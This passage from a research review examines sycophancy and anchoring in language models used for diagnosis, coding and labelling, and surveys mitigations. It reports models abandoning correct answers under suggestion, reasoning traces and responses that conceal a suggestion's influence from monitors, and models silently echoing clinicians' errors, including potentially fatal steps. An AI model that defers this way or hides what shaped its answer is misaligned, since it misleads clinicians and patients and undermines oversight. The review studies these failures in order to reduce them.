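Uncertainty makes an answer easier to change, but models also abandon correct answers that don't seem to be guesses. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly wherever the right option appeared among the choices. At least one of three wrong opinions still changed Llama's answer on 32.8% of these questions. Sharma and colleagues also found that assistants abandoned correct answers after stating high confidence in them, although stated confidence is a poor measure of a model's knowledge.

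Weak knowledge therefore helps explain which answers change, but it can't explain why the model gives a bare assertion so much weight. Excessive reliance on the prompt best fits the results on speakers and difficulty, but it has the least direct support. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on more and less reliable prompts to see whether the reliance changed.

### When the written reasoning turns

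*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) searches reasoning traces for the point where a model starts to follow a user's suggestion. The study used four small reasoning models and school science questions. In each conversation, a simulated user shared personal worries over several messages, then asked a question and suggested a wrong answer.

To test a sentence, Duszenko cut the trace just before it, had the model finish the trace 20 times, and counted the correct answers. He then repeated this with the cut just after the sentence. If including the sentence lowered accuracy by at least 50 percentage points, he called it a *sycophantic anchor*, a sentence that commits the model to the user's answer. A sentence that raised accuracy by at least that much was a *correct anchor*.

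In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation mark the boundaries of tectonic plates. The model at first favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentioned the destroyed village and leaned towards tidal waves, and the log-odds of the right answer over the user's fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

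Duszenko then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise anchors from the model's internal activity at the end of each sentence. It distinguished sycophantic anchors from correct ones with a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85%, depending on the model, where guessing would score 50%. A probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, scored 55% to 68% at predicting a sycophantic anchor. Duszenko concludes that the prompt does not determine the outcome and that the commitment builds up during the reasoning. That is plausible for the model that scored 55%, but 68% is well above chance, and a simple probe can miss information that is present in the model's activity.

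The probe of internal activity did not always outperform a classifier that saw only the words. In a test that included weaker anchors, the classifier scored 76% on Falcon-H1R-7B and the probe scored 67%. On the Llama-based model, the probe scored 92% and the classifier scored 77%.

Duszenko also reports that 87% of sycophantic traces from the Llama-based model contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of correct ones, and takes this as a sign that correct reasoning is spread over many sentences. Much of the difference could arise simply because a model that already has an 80% chance of answering correctly can lose 50 percentage points in one sentence but can gain at most 20.

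The number of anchors is also surprisingly high. Duszenko reports 1,462 sycophantic anchors in 509 traces. Most of the traces contained no strong anchor, so the rest would average about ten each. Accuracy would have to recover repeatedly within a trace for that many sentences to each lower it by 50 points. Some of the labels may therefore be unreliable.

Linzmayer and Elhadad used a related method, *transplant resampling*, on medical questions. They selected 40 traces in which R1-14B had adopted the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. In 20 of these the suggestion was a bare answer, and in the other 20 it used invented evidence. They cut each trace at every fourth sentence, placed the text before the cut under the same question with the suggestion removed, and had the model finish it 30 times. Because the new prompt contained no suggestion, any remaining pull towards the wrong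 answer had to come from the reasoning already written.

When the suggestion came with invented evidence, the model gave the wrong answer in half of its completions after being given a median of 35% of the trace, compared with 72% when the suggestion was a bare answer. False evidence seems to change the argument early, while a bare answer may affect the conclusion and leave most of the argument intact. In 40 other traces where the model had resisted the suggestion, the suggestion's influence also faded earlier with evidence (29% of the way through) than with a bare answer (55%).

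These figures come from a few hand-picked traces of one small model, with no comparison to traces written without a suggestion. R1-14B may commit to an answer late even without one. In Duszenko's study, by contrast, sycophantic anchors were most common 5% to 15% of the way through the trace. There, the user's suggestion stayed in the prompt, so an early sentence accepting it could have a large effect on the rest. The personal story may also have given the model something to build an argument on, as invented evidence does.

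### Reasoning can correct an answer or disguise the influence

Feng and colleagues asked six models to answer either directly or after reasoning step by step. Wrong suggestions came from the user ("I think") or from an authority such as a Stanford professor. The table shows how often each model adopted a wrong suggestion on questions it had first answered correctly.

| Model | User, direct answer | User, with reasoning | Authority, direct answer | Authority, with reasoning |
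|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning helped five of the six models, some of them greatly, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the user about twice as often when it reasoned. All six date from early 2025 or before, and extra reasoning had mixed effects on the newer models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

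When a model reasoned and still adopted the suggestion, its written reasoning often hid the suggestion's influence. On questions with a right answer, the most common flaw was an abrupt switch, where the reasoning supported a different option, or none, but the model concluded with the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that led to the suggested answer. On questions without a right answer, such as moral dilemmas, it usually listed only the advantages of the suggested side. The length, vocabulary, sentence structure and tone of the reasoning hardly changed, so a reader could not have detected the influence from the style.

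Resistance to a suggestion was often just as hard to see in the reasoning. When a model followed a suggestion in its direct answer but rejected it after reasoning, the trace usually did not mention the suggestion. Internal measurements from three of the models suggest that, on average, they leaned towards the suggested answer before writing anything, and that the reasoning then strengthened or reversed this lean. Feng and colleagues sorted the traces by final answer, so each group was bound to end on the expected side, but the early lean is still informative.

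### What the visible response leaves out

Doctors and auditors usually see a model's response but not its full reasoning trace, which the leading commercial providers withhold. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked both for any mention of the planted suggestion, using 1,153 questions in which the suggestion had no stated source. The two open models mentioned it in 81% to 98% of their traces. Their visible responses, and those of GPT-5.4, mentioned it much less often.

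| Model | Responses that don't mention a bare answer | Of those, share that adopted it | Responses that don't mention invented evidence | Of those, share that adopted its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 73% | 88% | 10% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93% | 72% | 54% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 61% | 52% | 2% |

Part of the gap between bare answers and invented evidence comes from the scoring. A response counted as mentioning a bare answer only if it referred to the suggestion itself, but it counted as mentioning an invented fact even if the model presented the fact as its own knowledge. A doctor reading such a response would see the false claim but might not realise it came from the prompt.

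When a prompt only suggests an answer, a response that doesn't mention the suggestion gives readers almost no indication of whether the model followed it. GPT-5.4 adopted the suggested answer on about 64% of all these questions and in 61% of the responses that didn't mention it. When the prompt contains invented evidence for a false option, the model is less likely to have followed the evidence if its response doesn't mention it. GPT-5.4 adopted the false option on about 21% of these questions, but in only 2% of the responses that didn't mention the evidence. A reader who doesn't know what was in the prompt can't tell which case applies.

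### What a clinician or auditor can learn from a rationale

A reader may notice signs of influence even when the text never mentions the suggestion. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this using a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, as a monitor. It received the original case and either a trace or a response, but not the suggestion or the correct answer. It then rated how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the answer. They set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flagged 5% of answers given without a suggestion, and measured the share of influenced answers it caught.

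| Text the monitor read | Caught with general instructions | Caught with a list of warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | 46% | 78% |
| R1-14B, trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B, response | 18% | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b, response | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, response | 11% | 19% |

The warning signs included a conclusion that went further than the reasoning supported, and reliance on a source or finding that wasn't in the case. The researchers tested the list on the same data they used to draw it up, so the results probably overstate how well it works. When there had been no suggestion, the monitor gave similar ratings to right and wrong answers, so it wasn't just detecting wrong answers.

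Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 responses from GPT-5.4, and a suggestion has influenced 100 of them. At the rates in the table, the monitor with the list would catch 19 of those 100 and wrongly flag 45 other responses, so most of its warnings would be false. If the traces were as revealing as those of gpt-oss-120b, it would catch 78, with the same number of false alarms. Access to the trace matters more here than the strength of the model.

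A written rationale is still useful for checking particular claims. A clinician can look up a threshold the model cites, confirm that a finding is in the record, and judge whether the conclusion follows from the argument. An auditor can check a billing code against the official guidelines in the same way. These checks work best when the model was misled by false evidence, because the rationale then contains a claim to check. They work less well when the model was given a suggested answer with no evidence, because its argument may look sound even though the conclusion is wrong.

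A sound argument for a diagnosis doesn't show that the model would have chosen it without a suggestion. A model can write a reasonable argument for either of two neighbouring codes or similar diseases. To find out whether a suggestion changed the answer, the auditor has to rerun the case without the suggestion, preferably several times, and compare the results.

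## What happens to second opinions when people and models work together

A second opinion is useful because it could have differed from the first. If a colleague tends to repeat whatever diagnosis a doctor mentions, the colleague's agreement is very little evidence that the diagnosis is right. The same is true of a model that shifts its answer towards one given in the prompt.

### What agreement is worth

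Suppose a clinician picks the right diagnosis from four options in 75% of cases, and a model does so in 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to fail on the cases the clinician gets wrong, and that each, when wrong, is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. Both are right in 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5% of cases. Both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% of cases, and in a third of those (0.8% of all cases) they choose the same wrong option. They therefore agree in 68.3% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 67.5/68.3 = 98.8% of the time.

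Now suppose the model sees the clinician's answer and copies it in a random half of cases. In that half, the two always agree but are right only 75% of the time. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Outcome | Independent model | Model that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 675 | 712 |
| Agree, both wrong | 8 | 129 |
| Disagree, model right | 225 | 113 |
| Disagree, clinician right | 75 | 38 |
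| Disagree, both wrong | 17 | 8 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 98.8% | 84.7% |

When the clinician and the copying model agree, their answer is less reliable than the one the model would have given alone. The copying model may still look like the better partner because it agrees with the clinician in 84% of cases, compared with 68% for the independent model. The clinician makes 250 errors in these 1,000 cases. The independent model disagrees with 242 of them, and the copying model with only 121.

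A clinician and a model can make the same errors even when they answer separately. In the extreme case, the clinician chooses the same wrong option every time the model is wrong. They then agree on the right answer in 750 cases and on a wrong one in 100, so 88% of their agreed answers are right.

### A trial of two orders

Everett and colleagues designed their system to produce two separate opinions and then compare them. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case by itself first, then compare its analysis with the clinician's, point out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 physicians in the trial, 39 were still in specialist training, and nearly all worked in internal medicine. They had an hour to complete up to six vignettes.

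The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to one of two orders. In the model-first group, 27 physicians saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians answered first, pasted their answers into the system with the vignette, and then revised or kept them. The model-first group averaged 85% and the clinician-first group 82%, compared with 75% for conventional resources alone. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

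The rise from 75% to 82% compares the clinician-first group's initial answers with the same clinicians' answers after they saw the model's analysis. No group reviewed its answers without a model, so part of the gain may have come from reviewing them a second time.

Neither group did better than GPT-4 alone, which averaged 87%. This seems to be common. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

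The order made more difference to the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer a doctor would act on. The model-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these parts. We would expect this if clinicians rely more on an analysis they see first, since GPT-4 was usually right. In the clinician-first group, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the model's analysis and fell in 12. Yet 96% of the model-first group and 97% of the clinician-first group said that seeing the model's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

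### Whether the model's opinion was independent

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that GPT-4's supposedly independent analysis often resembled what the clinician had pasted in. After the trial, Everett and colleagues checked this in 58 random cases, 29 from each group. GPT-4 listed five diagnoses per case and the clinicians listed three. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's list in 48% of cases (14 of 29) when the prompt contained them, and in 3% (1 of 29) when it did not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

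According to the paper's methods, the researchers compared both sets of GPT-4 lists with answers from the clinician-first group, who wrote them before seeing any output from the model. The 3% is therefore how often GPT-4 and a clinician reach the same three diagnoses separately, and the rest of the 48% is probably due to the clinician's text. Clinicians in the model-first group had already seen GPT-4's list, so using their answers would have raised the overlap in that group and could not explain a figure of 3%.

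The comparison has other weaknesses. All 58 cases came from two vignettes, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether two diagnoses matched. The clinicians had also been asked for evidence for and against each diagnosis, so the text they pasted in may have contained good arguments as well as the diagnoses themselves. GPT-4 could have been right to adopt some of their ideas, but its analysis was then no longer independent of theirs.

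Lopez and colleagues repeated the test with better controls. They ran GPT-4o 20 times on each case, both with and without the answer a clinician had written in the trial. GPT-4o's list included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses in 8.3% of runs without the clinician's answer and 79.4% of runs with it, despite an instruction not to mimic the clinician.

### How a clinician's errors become the model's

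Lopez and colleagues then used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to test whether this overlap does harm. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, most at several levels of reasoning effort, for 21 configurations in all. Each model received the case alone, with an expert's list of diagnoses, or with the same list with the correct diagnosis removed.

The expert's list made the models include the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they could copy it from the list. The flawed list made them include it 5.4 points less often. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points and GPT-5 without reasoning's fell by 10.4, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

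An average loss of 5.4 points is much milder than the copying in the invented example. But the models became more accurate when the clinician was right and less accurate when the clinician was wrong, which is the opposite of what a second opinion should do. If most clinicians' lists contain the correct diagnosis, average accuracy could rise while the model gets worse at catching clinicians' mistakes.

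The flawed input also included harmful next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of 20 runs, and 30% of them in more than half the runs. Across all 21 configurations, the averages were 32% and 5%.

Lopez and colleagues call this "silent content echoing", because the model presents the clinician's idea as part of its own analysis. They distinguish it from sycophancy, which they describe as agreement the clinician can see. Under the broader definition used here, an echo can be sycophancy, anchoring or justified deference. Their distinction still matters in practice, because a doctor can discount open flattery but not an echo that looks like a separate opinion.

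A clinician may also argue with a model that disagrees. Lopez and colleagues tested this by having a simulated clinician argue for a different diagnosis, which was sometimes correct and sometimes plausible but wrong.

| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
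| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

We can apply these rates to the invented example to estimate how often a model that concedes is giving up a correct answer. When the independent model and the clinician disagreed, the model was right in 225 cases and the clinician in 75. A model that gave way as readily as GPT-4o would concede in about 218 of the 225 and all of the 75, so about three-quarters of the answers it abandoned would be correct. GPT-5 with reasoning would concede in about 15 of the 225 and 20 of the 75, so when it conceded, the clinician would be slightly more likely to be right. But it would keep its wrong answer in most of the cases where the clinician was right.

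### When the model misleads the clinician

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested the opposite influence, that of a model on physicians. In mid-2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the vignettes.

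The physicians who received some wrong advice scored 73.3% on average, and the others scored 84.9%. The statistically adjusted gap was 14.0 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second group. These averages include the three vignettes with correct advice. If the first group did as well as the second on those three, it chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger than the gap between the groups.

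It is debatable whether this was automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. No group in the trial worked without GPT-4o, and correct advice presumably raised the second group's scores, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues scored 75% without a model, close to the 73.3% here. The cases and physicians were different, so this only hints that wrong advice on half the vignettes may have cancelled out the benefit of correct advice without leaving the physicians worse off overall.

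The physicians may also have been justified in deferring to GPT-4o, since they didn't know that the researchers had altered half of its answers. Their deference could still be called bias, because each vignette contained the facts needed to question the advice and the physicians' training had prepared them to do so. A group without AI advice would show how much harm the errors did, and telling some physicians how often the advice was right would show whether they gave it too much weight.

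Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category they believed an AI had suggested. A wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

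Doctors can also trust a model too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but seeing its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight.

Evidence from real consultations is also more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not, and it did little better than chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the test could easily miss a doctor who occasionally adopted a wrong diagnosis.

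Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgment. Whichever opinion comes first can therefore compromise the other, unless the clinician and the model answer independently.

### From an echo to a false confirmation

Both influences can affect the same case. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia in a patient who actually has a pulmonary embolism, and mentions pneumonia in the prompt. The model lists pneumonia first and gives a sensible argument for it. The doctor takes this as independent support, stops considering an embolism and records pneumonia. The doctor is now more confident without any new facts about the patient, and the record contains a diagnosis that a model appears to have confirmed.

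In the invented example, a doctor who assumes the model is independent will expect 12 errors in every 1,000 agreed answers. If the model copies half the time, there will be about 153. The doctor can't easily notice this, because the agreed cases seem least in need of checking.

Suppose the doctor also adopts the model's answer in half of the cases where they still disagree. The next table compares the result with what would happen if the doctor did the same with an independent model.

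| After the doctor has seen the model's answer | Independent model | Model that copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and model agree | 84% | 92% |
| Doctor's final answer is right | 82.5% | 79% |
| Model's answer is right | 90% | 82.5% |

The model still helps the doctor, who would be right in only 75% of cases without it. But copying halves that benefit while increasing agreement. A hospital that judged the system by how often doctors and the model agreed would prefer the version with copying, even though it is less accurate.

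### How false confirmations enter reference data

Hospitals and researchers often treat a doctor's final diagnosis, or a code that a person has checked, as the correct answer, and use these *reference labels* to test models and train new ones. If the doctor's final answers in the example were used as the answer key, the copying model would score 92% on those 1,000 cases, although only 82.5% of its answers were right. A perfect model would score 79%, because it would be marked wrong on every case the doctor got wrong.

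In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this effect in codebook labelling. Their main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions, and a codebook with 20 labels. Five crowdworkers read each excerpt, and a label counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the screen.

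By majority vote, the crowdworkers chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions and 81 to 87% when they could, depending on how the screen presented them. Seeing the suggestions didn't make the crowdworkers faster, but they felt more confident and reported understanding the task better.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against labels from people who worked without help and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the increase came entirely from the change in the human labels. A repeat with Llama 3.1 70B gave a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.79.

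The second answer key may not be worse than the first. Crowdworkers choosing among 20 labels disagreed a good deal without help, and GPT-4 may have drawn their attention to labels they would have missed. The experiment can't show which key is closer to the truth, because no expert judged the labels. But a researcher who saw only the second score would wrongly conclude that people and GPT-4 independently read the excerpts in much the same way.

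The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. Without help, people labelled 4 excerpts as "Basing decisions on data", making it the rarest of the codebook's three personal motives for vaccination. With GPT-4's plain-text suggestions, they labelled 19 excerpts this way, and the motive tied for second.

Researchers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of reliable labels, but this check would not reveal the problem because, as Schroeder and colleagues point out, showing everyone the same suggestions raises agreement. The five crowdworkers unanimously chose 8% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they worked without help and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

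Adding a second model as a check may not help much either. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, which was higher than either model's match with the labels of the people who worked without help. The two models may apply the codebook in a similar way that differs from how people apply it.

Those labels were partly a matter of interpretation, but Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied a task with objectively right answers. They asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and knew which were wrong. Survey researchers call this *dependent verification*, because the checker sees the first coder's answer.

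The crowdworkers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the task's written rules. These errors resemble a billing code that looks plausible but breaks a coding guideline.

The rules were hard to apply, so deference doesn't fully explain the 31%. On one table where the suggested figure was right but depended on a technical distinction, only 21% of people accepted it. The study had no group that extracted the figures without a suggestion, so the number of errors people would have made alone is unknown. The study still shows that human review lets many errors through, especially those that take expertise to recognise.

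Among the crowdworkers who had answered an earlier survey, those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors. Having to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion made people reject fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

Beck and colleagues warn that the wrong labels people accept from a model can end up in the training data of later models. A model trained on those labels will tend to repeat the earlier model's mistakes, and a test that uses labels from the same process will count those mistakes as correct.

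## Methods for reducing the effect of suggestions

The surest way to keep a suggestion from influencing a model is to get the model's answer before the suggestion enters the prompt. When that isn't possible, a hospital can reword the prompt, use another model or change the model itself, but the evidence for these methods is weaker. Some of them also make a model reject good suggestions along with bad ones.

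### Getting the model's answer first

In an *independent first pass*, the software sends the case to the model without anyone else's answer and saves the reply. It then compares that reply with the clinician's diagnosis or the existing code. The trial by Everett and colleagues presented the comparison as a table that marked each diagnosis as coming from the clinician, the model or both, with the main evidence for and against it. But in the clinician-first group, GPT-4 received the clinician's answer before writing its own. *Diagnostic Teammate*, an online demonstration that cites the trial, avoids this by making two separate requests to the model that share no conversation history.

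A separate call that omits the suggestion keeps it from affecting the answer, which an instruction to ignore the suggestion can't guarantee. If *x* is the case and *s* is the suggestion, the separate call draws its answer *y* from P(*y* | *x*). Adding an instruction *i* to ignore the suggestion draws the answer from P(*y* | *x*, *s*, *i*), which may differ from P(*y* | *x*). To make them match, the model would have to work out what it would have answered without *s* while *s* is still in its input.

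Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, measured how badly models do this. They compared models' answers on 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender in the prompt. The table shows the average distance between the two answers in log-odds, where 0 means the model answered as if it didn't know the person's race and gender.

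| Instruction about race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore this information | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate what you would have decided without it | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Read a version without it, then judge only that version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave without the information. Part of this extra distance may come from adding any instruction at all, since the comparison prompts had none, and the instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups. But the results provide no evidence that a model told to ignore a suggestion will answer as if it had never received one.

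Christian and Mazor then gave each model the option of querying a copy of itself with a prompt it wrote. When told to ignore race and gender or to imagine not knowing them, the models used this option in only 8% to 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 also left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the prompts it wrote for its copy. Hospital software would therefore be safer if it made the separate call every time instead of leaving the decision to the model. Christian and Mazor report that models became much less sycophantic when they received the answer of a copy that hadn't seen the user's opinion, although the models sometimes overrode that answer in the user's favour.

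In diagnosis, having the model write its list in a separate call, without seeing the clinician's, should remove most of the overlap that Lopez and colleagues found between GPT-4o's lists and the clinicians'. But the model then gets no help when the clinician's list is good, so the clinician's ideas have to be added when the two lists are compared.

If a model writes the comparison, it has both answers in its input and may shift towards the clinician's. The software should therefore display the model's saved first answer unchanged. For billing codes, an ordinary program can compare the two lists without a second call to the model.

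Separating the steps also makes the procedure more reliable. Everett and colleagues used one long prompt for the whole process, and GPT-4 left out the joint analysis in 10% of the clinician-first cases. Six of the 43 physicians in the clinician-first group didn't follow the instructions in every case, for example by pasting in only the vignette. Asking the physician to answer first may also take longer. Excluding those six physicians, the clinician-first group averaged 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the model-first group.

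A separate call can't hide a suggestion in the patient's record, such as a mistaken diagnosis copied from an old note. *Benchmarking and Mitigate Psychological Sycophancy in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a method called VIPER for models that interpret medical images. VIPER first filters out content that isn't evidence, then has the model answer in a format that puts the evidence first. The paper reports that this reduces sycophancy and preserves diagnostic reasoning. Written records would be harder to filter, because a sentence such as "looks like pneumonia again" contains both an opinion and a fact about the patient's history.

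### Giving the decision to another model

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested a "dual-system" design. One model talked to the simulated patient, and o1-mini then read the transcript and chose the diagnosis. The table compares this with having the first model do both. The last two columns show how many percentage points accuracy fell when the patient believed in a wrong diagnosis instead of giving a balanced account.

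| Model that talked to the patient | Accuracy with biased patient, one model | Accuracy with biased patient, o1-mini decides | Loss from bias, one model | Loss from bias, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8% | 75.5% | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48.5% | 67.3% | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35.5% | 65.8% | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 72.8% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
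| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 67.2% | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 25.0% | 63.7% | 39.0 | 14.8 |

According to the study, the design recovered about 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy for every model except GPT-4o. Recovery could exceed 100% because o1-mini was better at diagnosis and also raised accuracy with balanced patients. The biased patient still lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 14.8 points when o1-mini made the decision, and the loss grew for GPT-4o.

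This is probably because o1-mini read the whole conversation, including the patient's belief and the first model's replies. The bias hurt o1-mini's performance much less when it conducted the consultations itself. The other models may have agreed with the patient or failed to ask about findings that suggested a different diagnosis. Giving o1-mini only the symptoms and test results might work better, but the study didn't test this.

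### Changing the prompt

The same study tested three instructions with the biased patient. One warned the model to look for bias in what the patient said, another told it to consider all relevant medical aspects, and the third told it to separate objective facts from subjective statements before deciding. The researchers dropped a fourth strategy, which used worked examples, because its format didn't suit a test with single-letter answers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

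| Model | Look for bias | Consider all relevant aspects | Separate facts from opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.5 | +3.7 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.5 | +5.5 | +2.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | +1.8 | +4.3 | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | +2.2 | +4.8 | −2.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −2.5 | +2.5 | −7.0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | +7.8 | +4.6 | −5.9 |

Only the instruction to consider all relevant aspects helped every model, and it didn't mention bias. It recovered about half of the loss for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but much less for the others. It may improve diagnosis in general rather than reduce bias, since the study reports its effect only with biased patients. The instruction to separate facts from opinions made four of the six models worse. Patients mix the two when they describe an illness, so a model that tries to discard the opinions may also discard real symptoms.

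Asking a model to check its reasoning can also do harm. Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026) summarises a preprint by Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee, who tested ten open models on 1,430 medical questions and 294 maths problems. The user supplied a wrong answer, a bad argument for it, or both. An instruction to "verify the reasoning first" helped some models and had no effect on others, but four of the ten performed worse, though the summary doesn't give figures for how much. It plausibly suggests that these four couldn't reason well enough to find the mistake, so more thinking gave them more chances to justify the wrong answer.

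In seven of the ten models, a wrong answer and a bad argument together lowered accuracy by less than the sum of their separate effects. This is weak support for the conclusion in Yesil Science's summary that a defence needs to deal with only one of them. If each lowered accuracy by 20 points alone and the two together lowered it by 25, removing one would still leave a loss of 20 points.

When a suggestion can't be withheld from the model, neutral wording can weaken its effect. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models followed a wrong opinion less often when the prompt attributed it to a third person instead of the user. This held for every model and level of claimed expertise tested. Software could easily change "I think this is pneumonia" to "a clinician suggested pneumonia". The rewording should keep any doubt the clinician expressed, because models follow flat assertions more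 readily. Third-person wording addresses sycophancy but probably does little to reduce anchoring.

When the suggestion is a shortlist, the prompt should include a "none of these fits" option. This can prevent many wrong codes, but it leaves more cases for a person to decide. Asking for evidence for and against each option is also sensible. A checklist of this kind helped in the code-smell experiment, although that prompt also differed in other ways.

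Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, doesn't solve the problem. In the study with simulated biased patients, researchers tried four settings, from 1.0 down to 0. With balanced patients, lower settings raised accuracy by 3.2 points for GPT-4o and 4.7 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. With biased patients, lower settings didn't consistently help, and they reduced the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B by 13.3 points.

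Suppose a suggestion has changed a model's probabilities so that the suggested wrong answer has 50%, the right answer has 40%, and the other options share 10%. At a temperature of 1, the model gives the right answer in 40% of runs. At a temperature of 0, it picks the most probable option, so it is wrong every time.

### Training a model to resist

Developers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, researchers fine-tuned two models to refuse requests for medical misinformation. The models then refused 99% to 100% of these requests. They didn't start refusing reasonable requests, and they still did well on ten tests of general and biomedical knowledge.

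This is encouraging, but refusing to write something false is different from keeping a diagnosis when a doctor suggests another. A model could pass both parts of this test and still accept a wrong billing code or reject a correct one. According to Mass General Brigham, the researchers also warn that fine-tuning can't easily account for every trait that leads a model to give illogical answers, and that users need training too.

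Training only on wrong suggestions risks the overcorrection that *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* found. A training set therefore needs both right and wrong suggestions, with enough information to tell them apart.

### Steering a model while it answers

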